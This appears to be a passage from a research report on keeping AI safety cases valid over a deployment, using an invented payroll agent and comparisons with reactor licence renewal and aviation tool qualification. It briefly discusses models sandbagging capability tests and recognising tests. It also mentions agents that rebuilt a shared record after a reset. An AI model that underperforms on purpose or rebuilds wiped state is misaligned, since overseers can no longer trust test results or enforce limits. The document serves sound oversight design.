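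NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Safety* defines a type of analysis by six conditions. The analysis must concern equipment within the scope of the renewal rule, consider the effects of ageing, and rely on an assumption about time based on the current licence term. The operator must have found it relevant to a safety decision. It must support a conclusion about whether the equipment can do its job and form part of the current basis for the licence.

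The operator has to list every such analysis. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Contents of application*, the operator can then show that each analysis remains valid for the extra years, extend the analysis to cover them, or show that it will adequately manage the effects of ageing.

*Examples of TLAA Evaluations using 10 CFR 54.21(c)(1)*, from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), collects cases that the NRC has accepted. One concerns a crane shared by two reactors at an unnamed plant. The original analysis covered the repeated stress that lifting puts on the crane's structure. The NRC accepted that this analysis remained valid for the longer period, which is the first of the three options.

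The table applies all three options to a crane like this one and to the payroll agent, assuming the company wants to keep the agent for another six months after June. The figures are invented.

| Option | A crane designed for 100,000 lifts | The payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis remains valid | At 300 lifts a year, the total over 60 years is 18,000 instead of 12,000 over 40 | The original tests used a larger and more useful library than the agent will have by the new end date |
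| The operator extends the analysis | Engineers recalculate the stress for 60 years and find it acceptable | Testers measure the agent's growth so far, project it to the new end date and find that it stays below the danger threshold |
| The operator manages the effects | Staff inspect the crane and repair any cracks | The developer retests the agent every month and deletes scripts or withdraws the agent if necessary |

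The first option is possible only if testers built a demanding library before release, and the payroll agent's testers had an empty one. The second needs a growth rate for dangerous tasks, which no published experiment provides. The third, for the agent, is a control argument. So on the evidence in this example, the developer couldn't use any of the three options to renew the inability claim without new tests.

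### What ageing has in common with learning

The list is the most useful thing to borrow from the US rule. Only some of the evidence in an agent's safety case gets weaker as the agent works. For example, a test run with an empty script library becomes weaker evidence as the agent saves scripts, while a demonstration that the model can't be downloaded is unaffected. If the developer lists in advance the evidence that will weaken, nobody has to reread the entire safety case to find out what an extension would affect.

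The crane example also shows why calendar time may be the wrong unit. The crane wears out through lifts, so a year of standing idle uses up very little of its life. A developer might similarly measure an agent's deployment window in sessions or saved scripts as well as months, particularly if many copies share a store.

The comparison is weaker on how much each unit adds. Engineers know a great deal about how repeated loads weaken steel, and they can test samples to destruction. Nobody has comparable data on how scripts add up to an attack, and a single script or password can take an agent over the danger threshold. A ten-year review interval is reasonable for a plant that mostly changes slowly, but an agent's interval would have to be based on measurements of how fast that agent changes.

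The US ageing review concentrates on long-lived structures, including the reactor vessel, piping and containment. It leaves out parts that work by moving, such as motors, and parts that the operator replaces after a fixed time. An agent's stored state is like these replaced parts if the developer regularly wipes it. If the wiping is complete, the state never gets old enough to need a long-term analysis, but in the Hugging Face incident, agents quickly rebuilt a shared record after an accidental reset.

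Each year after applying, and at least three months before the NRC expects to finish its review, the operator must also report changes to the basis of the licence that materially affect the application. AI reviews need a similar rule because the system can change before a review ends. The NRC reported in May 2026 that its fastest renewal review ever, for the Robinson plant, took just under 12 months, about twice as long as the payroll agent's whole deployment window.

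Under its rule, the NRC can grant a renewal only if it finds "reasonable assurance" that the operator will keep running the plant in accordance with the basis of its licence. This is a judgement about the operator's analyses and its plans for managing ageing. It doesn't give the probability needed for a period claim, so an AI developer couldn't copy the procedure to decide what value of ε to accept.

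On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would lengthen reactor licence renewals from 20 to 40 years, according to American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. The NRC's stated reason is that most US reactors are already running past 40 years and following their approved programmes for managing ageing. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

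Whether or not 40 years is wise, a reactor's good record is relevant evidence, because the same physical processes will continue and the operator has practice managing them. A learning agent's record is weaker evidence because it predates the agent's newest skills.

### When a software tool needs a new qualification

Engineers who write aircraft software use other software to check their work, such as a tool that finds code no test has exercised. If they rely on such a tool without checking its results, a fault in it could hide a fault in the aircraft, so they have to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. The standard for this is DO-330, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011.

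Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes when a tool that already has a qualification needs another, drawing on a 2013 guide to the standard by Pothon and colleagues:

1. If the tool, its required level of qualification, its operating requirements, its supporting records and its environment are all the same as before, engineers can reuse it without qualifying it again.
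2. If only the environment has changed, they can reuse it provided that the applicant, the company seeking approval, shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the operating requirements still apply.
3. If the tool has changed, the applicant must qualify it again. An impact analysis determines which of the earlier evidence still holds and which parts need new work.

Zietsman explains that a change's importance depends on whether it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives that the output supports. A one-line edit can therefore require new evidence when a much larger edit does not.

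As Zietsman describes DO-330, a tool keeps its qualification, however old it is, as long as neither the tool nor its environment changes. After a change, the applicant has to show that the qualification still holds, and only then is Zietsman right to call invalidation the default.

For the payroll agent, this approach has an advantage over rules that depend on whether anyone has modified the model, because the developer has work to do whether the 60 scripts count as part of the agent or part of its environment. If they count as part of the environment, since they are files on the company's computers, the developer would have to show that the March environment is equivalent to the one in December. If they count as part of the agent, the developer would need an impact analysis and new evidence where the old evidence no longer held. Under most AI laws, how the scripts are classified could determine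 whether anyone has to do anything.

Zietsman also describes how a safety argument can fail even when the software has not changed. In ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, a neural network reproduces a large table of instructions, and engineers can prove mathematically that the two match for every possible input. But the table assumes perfect sensors, limits on how aircraft manoeuvre, and other aircraft that cooperate. If any of these assumptions is false, the safety argument no longer holds, even though the network still matches the table. Similarly, the payroll agent's weights have not changed since its December test, but the test assumed an empty library.

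### The proposal to make approval lapse by default

In a June 2026 paper, Zietsman proposes that AI should have the same default as aviation tools. People now assume that a deployed AI system is acceptable until something goes wrong. Zietsman would instead have the deployer show that an approval is still valid, and calls this the appropriate default for high-stakes systems.

The detailed proposal is narrower and applies only to the documents that tell an AI system what to do, such as its standing instructions, a company's policy, or AGENTS.md, an instruction file for coding agents. Each document would name the events that end its validity, a date after which someone must check it even if none of those events has occurred, and the person responsible for starting the check. For a system that draws on a changing collection of documents, one such event might be the collection growing past a set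 limit.

Zietsman limits the proposal to documents because aviation's method of certifying software doesn't transfer well to AI systems. Engineers can trace each line of conventional code to a requirement, but they can't trace a model's weights this way. A written instruction doesn't change on its own, so a reviewer can check whether it is complete.

To show that current practice falls short, Zietsman had five AI models score 34 such documents. None of the documents stated when it would stop being valid. Zietsman designed the scoring system and acknowledges that the results can't independently validate it. This finding is still easy to believe, because a document either has an expiry condition or doesn't, but 34 documents is a small sample. The result also doesn't show that documents with expiry conditions lead to fewer accidents.

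The assumption that the document stays the same is a problem for agents that learn. The payroll agent, for example, writes some of its own instructions in its notes file. Even if a person wrote the official instructions and nobody edited them, a reviewer could confirm every word while the skill library next to them took the agent over the danger threshold. Zietsman accepts that a complete document can't constrain what an AI system does. He claims only that if the document names a limit and the system exceeds it, there is a record that a person should have reviewed the system.

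Applying the default to the inability claim itself would make more sense. The developer would state what the agent may have stored, and if the agent stored anything beyond that, the claim would lapse until someone showed that it was still true. This keeps aviation's burden of proof but applies it to what the agent can do, which is the subject of the safety case.

The default would still need adapting, because a software tool changes only when someone changes it, and that person knows about the change and can do the impact analysis first. The payroll agent, however, adds roughly 20 notes and scripts a week, so a claim that lapsed with every item would hardly ever be in force. The developer would have to justify a range of stored states in advance, and the claim would lapse only when the agent left that range or an assumption behind the range turned out to be false.

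The developer would also need someone to check whether the agent was still within the range. Today, the company can keep the agent's files private and the claim stays in place. If the claim lapsed by default, the company would have to let the developer test the library, run the tests itself, or stop relying on the claim.

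## Rewriting a safety case so that it covers a deployment period

A claim that lapses when the agent leaves a stated range needs a safety case written for that purpose. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a good structure to adapt. It sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it isn't capable enough. That conclusion no longer holds for the leading models, as OpenAI's Critical ratings show, but the structure still suits weaker models like the one behind the payroll agent.

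### From the top claim to a test result

The template uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. Goemans and colleagues also record *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

The template's top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It states this threshold in words because Goemans and colleagues think nobody can yet reliably convert test scores into a numerical risk. The template splits the claim into one about conventional attacks, which resemble known attacks, and one about novel attacks.

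For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technically skilled person with no security training uses the AI system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer claims that the system can't raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

To test this, the developer chooses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text in a target system. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. Testers should ideally set the pass mark by measuring how well people at each skill level do without the AI system.

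The test results come below the proxy tasks, along with the claim that the testers brought out the system's best performance. A score could be too low because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the model was sandbagging. The evidence against this includes fine-tuning and an independent review of the transcripts. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. The argument against sandbagging needs more support now that developers report models recognising tests.

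In the template, every claim is either true or false. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions assign probabilities to claims and carry them through the argument, and a claim covering a deployment period requires this.

### The branch that continues after release

Testers can't design exercises for attacks nobody has imagined, so the claim about novel attacks depends on what the developer does after release. It needs evidence that the developer adequately monitors the system and cyber threats generally, has a plan for revising the safety case when the context changes, and has an emergency plan for taking the system offline quickly.

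The revision plan supports only this branch. In the branch on conventional attacks, the test results describe the system as it was when the testers examined it. If the payroll agent's scripts later make it better at a well-known kind of attack, the claim about conventional attacks may become false, and nothing in that branch would require a retest.

The closest conventional equivalent to an update is a suggestion that testers watch public leaderboards for new ways of getting more out of similar models. Goemans and colleagues accept that some people will keep their improvements secret, so they recommend cautious thresholds. But testers can't learn from a leaderboard what one company's agent has saved.

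Learning after release also makes a shortcut in the template less reliable. The template requires developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least skill, because a system that fails at those is unlikely to manage anything harder. But after months of work on one network, an agent might find it easier to attack that network than to solve a beginner's exercise on an unfamiliar one. The tests therefore need to include a copy of the network the agent knows.

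### The payroll agent's claims, old and new

The table rewrites the payroll agent's safety case along these lines. It uses a tolerance, ε, of 1% for the period claim.

| Part of the case | Old claim | New claim | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The system is one fixed version of the model | The system is the model, the agent program and everything the agent can write to and read later, with rules for what it may save | A list of every place where the agent can leave text or code |
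| Top claim | The agent can't break into a corporate network without a skilled person's help | Until the expiry date, the chance that the agent reaches the danger threshold is at most 1% | The claims below, with a probability for each |
| Risk model | An untrained person asks the model for help | An untrained employee uses an agent that has worked on this network for months | An account of what the agent can learn about the network |
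| Proxy tasks | The agent fails them with an empty library | The agent stays below the threshold with any stored state in the range | Scores for fresh and aged agents on a copy of the network |
| Elicitation | The testers brought out the model's best performance | They also brought out the best use of the library | Results with several search methods, and with the agent pointed to the most relevant scripts |
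| Growth | None | The score rises by no more than a stated amount per month | Simulated months of work before release, then monthly tests |
| Changes | The developer revises the case if novel attacks appear | The claim lapses on the expiry date, or earlier if a reassessment trigger occurs | A list of triggers, and trials showing that someone notices them and acts |

The range of stored states needs limits on both size and content. It might allow up to 100 scripts and 20,000 tokens of notes, all from work that the company's engineers requested, and exclude passwords and access keys. The library had 60 scripts after three months. At that pace it would reach 100 at the end of May, so the claim would lapse a month before the deployment ends unless the developer had tested a wider range.

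Testers need agents that have built up memory through use, but none exist before release, so they have to simulate the work that fills that memory. They should use both ordinary requests and sequences of requests designed to help an attack. They should fill the memory to the limit, because results from a half-full memory are weak evidence about a full one. They should also test fresh agents, in case a cluttered memory hides an ability.

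After release, the developer could learn much more from the notes that agents store while working for customers, but these notes are private. The developer could send customers a test kit to run on their own computers and have them return only the scores. This would keep the notes private, but it would also give many companies the attack exercises, and agents might learn the answers once they leaked.

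The developer could also ask customers to volunteer. If 100 of its thousand customers agreed and none of their agents was over the threshold, the upper bound on the share over it would be about 3%, or 30 companies. Even this bound assumes that the volunteers are typical, and a security consultancy probably has both the most relevant scripts and the best reasons to refuse. Without real stores, a developer can still use simulated ones, but it should leave a wider margin for errors in the simulation.

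### Working out the expiry date

The developer's threshold of a 1% success rate on the full attack is hard to measure directly. Suppose the testers instead use 300 shorter exercises of varying difficulty and score the agent by the percentage it completes. They find that apprentices whose only aid is internet search complete 50% of the exercises, and they set the danger threshold at that score. All the figures are invented.

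In December the agent scores 20. The testers allow 6 points for uncertainty, so they plan for a true score of up to 26. If the score can grow by at most g points a month, the number of months until it could reach the threshold is:

T = (threshold − score − uncertainty) / g

With growth of 4 points a month, T is (50 − 20 − 6) / 4, or six months. With growth of 8 points a month, T is three months.

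The growth rate in the formula should be the fastest that the developer is prepared to plan for. If the developer uses the average rate from simulated histories, agents that learn faster may cross the threshold before the claim expires. The 1% tolerance has to cover both the chance that the true starting score is above 26 and the chance that growth is faster than g. The developer could allow 0.5% for each, because the chance that at least one is true is at most the sum of the two.

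With 300 exercises, an allowance of 6 points gives about 99.5% confidence in the starting score. (Treating confidence as a probability is a simplification.) For growth, the rule of three requires a large number of simulated histories, about 600, none of which grows faster than g.

More accurate testing in December would extend the six months only slightly. Running four times as many exercises would cut the uncertainty from 6 points to 3 and add about three weeks, while halving the growth rate would add another six months. The developer would therefore gain more from slowing down what the agent accumulates, or at least from measuring it well, than from refining the release-day test.

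The formula gives the latest possible date, which is when the cautious estimate of the score reaches the threshold. If a retest and a decision together take a month, the developer has to start the retest by the end of the fifth month. If no decision comes in time, the claim lapses, and the developer has to stop the agent or justify its use another way.

New test results also change the expiry date. Suppose the developer planned for growth of 4 points a month and expected a score of about 32 at the end of March, but the agent scores 38. It has gained an average of 6 points a month. At this score, the same 300 exercises leave an uncertainty of about 7 points, so the time left is (50 − 38 − 7) / 6 months, or about 25 days. The claim now expires in late April instead of at the end of June. Part of the increase may be chance, but the developer would need more tests to establish that and shouldn't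 keep the claim in force by assuming it.

### When ability grows in jumps

The formula assumes steady growth, but an agent finds scripts and passwords one at a time. Suppose it makes useful discoveries at random, once every three months on average, and each adds 12 points. Growth still averages 4 points a month, but an agent that starts at 26 reaches 50 with its second discovery, which could come at any time.

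The chance of at least two discoveries is about 59% over six months, 26% over three months, and 4.5% over one month. The claim would have to expire after about nine days to keep this chance at the 0.5% that the developer allowed for growth. So the same starting score and average growth support a window of six months in one case and nine days in the other.

A developer therefore has to find out whether an agent's abilities grow steadily or in jumps, as well as how fast they grow. The simulated histories can show this if the testers record each agent's score every month, because an average over hundreds of agents will look smooth even when every agent's score rises in jumps. The testers can also check in advance for groups of graded exercises that all depend on the same step. If one script lets the agent complete 40 such exercises, the agent's score will jump by 13 points.

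No expiry date protects against a single change that is large enough to invalidate the claim, such as the agent saving an administrator's password. The rewritten case therefore excludes saved passwords from the range it covers, so someone has to make sure that the agent doesn't save any.

### When limited memory makes it a control argument

A scanner that blocks passwords, a cap of 100 scripts, and a program that wipes the agent's notes every night are all safeguards. They are among the easiest ways to slow the agent's growth, but a safety case is no longer about inability if removing such a measure would make its claim false.

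Some limits are part of the system's ability, such as the amount of text the model can take in at once, which nobody can change by editing a setting. However, a customer or a thief could remove a cap in the agent program, and the agent would then keep accumulating scripts. The expectation that engineers will ask only for payroll work is an assumption about use, and it fails if someone sets out to teach the agent to attack networks.

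The clearest solution is to write two claims. The inability claim is that the agent stays below the threshold with any stored state in the range. The control claim is that the stored state stays in that range. Tests on aged agents support the inability claim. To test the control claim, a red team has to try to get text past the cap or the wipe. The agent should be given the chance to try too, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident soon rebuilt their message board after a reset. The developer also has to show who can switch the limits off.

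Testers can measure how much the case depends on these limits by running some simulated histories without them. If those agents also stay below 50 for the whole window, the inability claim doesn't depend on the limits, which only add to the margin. If they don't, the claim depends partly on the limits, and the safety case should state this.

The labels for these arguments can mislead because papers use them differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control arguments from "intrinsic" ones, in which the system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". But one of its examples of an intrinsic limit is a model trained to refuse. Clymer and colleagues would treat that as trustworthiness, because the model may still have the ability. To tell what kind of argument a safety case makes, readers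 need to know which safeguards the testers removed.

### Choosing reassessment triggers

An expiry date sets the longest time a claim can last, and reassessment triggers end it sooner if something important changes. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that developers should decide in advance which changes invalidate a claim, which signals count as sufficient warning, and how much retesting follows. Otherwise, developers may learn from monitoring that a system has changed but be unable to tell whether the earlier approval still holds.

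They describe three common ways that evidence about an agent becomes outdated: changes to its memory or the documents it retrieves, changes to its tools, and changes to its surroundings and workload. They also warn that the age of evidence doesn't determine whether it is valid, so they define triggers by the claim that a change affects.

An agent with text memory is a good candidate for this approach. Chen and colleagues note that the points at which memory is written, stored, retrieved and used are comparatively visible. A developer can therefore count scripts as the agent saves them, or record when it retrieves one during a test. The payroll agent's triggers might look like this:

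| Change | Signal | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| The library has grown by 20 scripts | A count in the agent program | Runs the exercises with the whole library attached |
| The agent has saved a password or key | A scanner that checks everything the agent saves | Suspends the claim, deletes the item and checks where else the agent may have copied it |
| The agent has gained a new tool, permission or search method | The record of software changes | Repeats the tests on fresh and aged agents |
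| The agent scores 31 or more | The monthly test | Recalculates the expiry date and decides whether to withdraw the agent |
| Other people get much more out of the same model | Leaderboards and public reports | Repeats the elicitation |

The developer has to act at a score of 31 because the agent can keep improving before the developer responds. Suppose the agent's score could rise by 8 points a month, tests are a month apart, and the developer needs two weeks to act after each test. The score could then rise by 12 points in the month and a half between one test and the developer's response to the next. Subtracting those 12 points and another 7 for uncertainty from 50 gives 31.

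This works for steady growth, but with jumps the response may come too late. If the agent really starts at 26, a jump of 12 points takes it to 38. The next monthly test should reveal this, but there is still a 28% chance that the second jump comes before the developer acts. Goemans and colleagues list slow monitoring among the defeaters of their claim about novel attacks. Another is that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. A trigger is more convincing if the developer has committed publicly to what will follow, or if someone outside the company can enforce it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and revoke its certification if it doesn't.

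None of this helps much once a developer has published the weights. Anyone who downloads them can ignore the expiry date, remove the triggers and keep their agent's notes forever. The developer can't rely on a growth rate either, because any steady rate eventually takes the score over the threshold. Instead, the developer would have to show that ability levels off safely below 50, however long the agent works and whatever anyone teaches it. That would be hard to show for a model that starts at 20. Goemans and colleagues likewise expect safety cases for open models to need more foresight.

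The triggers have had little testing. Mirto and colleagues illustrate theirs with invented cases. In one, a hospital agent is about to give advice on medication using kidney results that are 105 minutes old, and a monitor blocks it because the rule allows only 60. The 60-minute limit is also invented, and no hospital ran the system. They also had little research to draw on. Of the 262 papers they mapped, only 14 were mainly about whether evidence stays valid over time, and they classed 209 as studies of systems that don't adapt.

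### Comparing each version with a fixed limit

Lee and colleagues propose a pattern for safety cases that developers update continuously. The claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a given update. To support it, the developer shows that it followed a change-control procedure, that the system does not score statistically significantly worse on safety benchmarks than the previous version or another system, and that running indicators are within limits set beforehand. Each piece of evidence carries a date and a link to earlier versions.

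This suits a product like Cursor's Composer, which has distinct versions. For the payroll agent, the developer would have to create versions artificially, for instance by starting a new version after every 20 scripts.

Comparing each version with the previous one could also miss slow growth, as it could with Composer. With 300 exercises, a 6-point rise anywhere between 20 and 50 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so five updates that each add 6 points could take the agent from its December score to the danger threshold unnoticed. Using fewer exercises would make slow growth even harder to detect.

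The fixed limits on running indicators would catch the problem if the exercise score were one of the indicators. A stricter rule is to accept a version only if the top of its score's uncertainty range is below the danger threshold. Inconclusive results then count against the claim, so the developer has a reason to test more instead of less.

Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government system that uses GPT-4o to help evaluate tenders, with 200 synthetic cases. That trial used the pattern for comparing an AI system with the human process it replaces, so it provides no evidence about how well the pattern for continuous updates works.

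### Keeping a register of evidence

When a safety case has several kinds of evidence that expire at different times, someone has to keep track of them. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes an Evidence Validity Register for this. R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) is a method for deciding whether an organisation may deploy a particular AI system, with its tools, permissions and memory.

Each entry in the register links a claim to its supporting test and records the exact configuration tested. It also gives the date of the evidence, a review date, an optional expiry date, and the changes that would invalidate the evidence. Permission to operate the system can't last beyond the earliest expiry date among the evidence it depends on. If the growth estimate for the payroll agent expires in three months, permission to run the agent can't last longer than that, even if the network security certificate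 is valid for a year.

The register also limits how much a change invalidates. The developer declares whether each piece of evidence depends on a component critically, moderately or only slightly, and rates each change as a patch, a minor change or a major one. Srivastava gives a default response for each combination:

| The evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
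|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | A person reviews the evidence | Retest | The evidence is invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | A person reviews the evidence | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | A person reviews the evidence |

While a retest is pending, the old evidence can support the current deployment until a stated deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved in the register, and an unresolved claim doesn't count as safe.

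For the payroll agent, the register also needs a limit on accumulated small changes. The tests with an empty library depend critically on memory, and a single new script looks like a patch, so a person would have to review the evidence after each of the roughly 20 items that the agent saves every week, or about 520 times in six months. If the developer declared the dependence moderate, none of the 520 items would have any effect. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't model how small changes add up, and tells organisations to set a cumulative limit. If the developer counted every 20 scripts as one minor change, the payroll agent would need a retest about once a month.

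Srivastava demonstrates the method on an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. None of 25 attempts to force a refund above the permitted limit succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate was still 13.7%, above the 10% maximum set in advance, so the claim stayed unresolved. After a separate check on refunds was added, 60 more attempts also failed. The bound fell to 6%, and the claim counted as supported for a limited pilot.

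Srivastava says the counts are fictional. The example then applies four changes to the register, which are a small edit to the agent's instructions, a change to a safeguard, and a minor and a major update to the model. None is a change to memory. The public software package for R-BED includes the register only in a separate demonstration script. Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions, although Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that others could test.

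### The cost of renewal

One of those hypotheses is that teams can keep such records at an acceptable cost. At 300 exercises a month, the total over the deployment is 1,800 for one company and 1.8 million for a thousand companies with separate stores. The developer would therefore have to test a sample of the agents, including more of those that hold unusual scripts or do security work. Mirto and colleagues mention adaptive monitoring, which is lighter while risk is low and intensifies when warning signs appear. This would save money if growth is steady, but a sudden jump may give no warning.

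Srivastava instead sets the maximum length of an authorisation by risk: 90 days for the highest-priority systems, 180 for the next group and 365 for the rest. These defaults are illustrative and don't come from data. For the payroll agent, 90 days would be about right if its score grew by 8 points a month, but much too long if it grew in jumps. A fixed limit is easier to administer, but the developer should shorten it whenever the growth estimate gives an earlier date.

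If the budget doesn't cover every test, Srivastava recommends funding the highest-priority tests first, reserving some money for random audits, and listing the tests that went unfunded. An untested agent should count as unresolved, but without the list a busy developer might keep relying on the agent's old result.

Frequent renewal can also become a formality. A reviewer who has approved five unremarkable libraries in a row may read the sixth less carefully, and everyone involved will usually want the agent to keep running. Clymer and colleagues suggest reviewing a *risk case* alongside the safety case, so that someone has the job of arguing that the system is dangerous. For renewals, this person could search the library for the combination of scripts most useful in an attack and show the reviewers what the agent can do with it.

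Developers can also test whether reviews work. Srivastava would credit human oversight only after a trial with planted errors at a realistic workload. For the payroll agent, testers could occasionally submit a library with four scripts they know take the agent over the threshold. If the reviewers renew the claim anyway, their earlier approvals deserve little weight.
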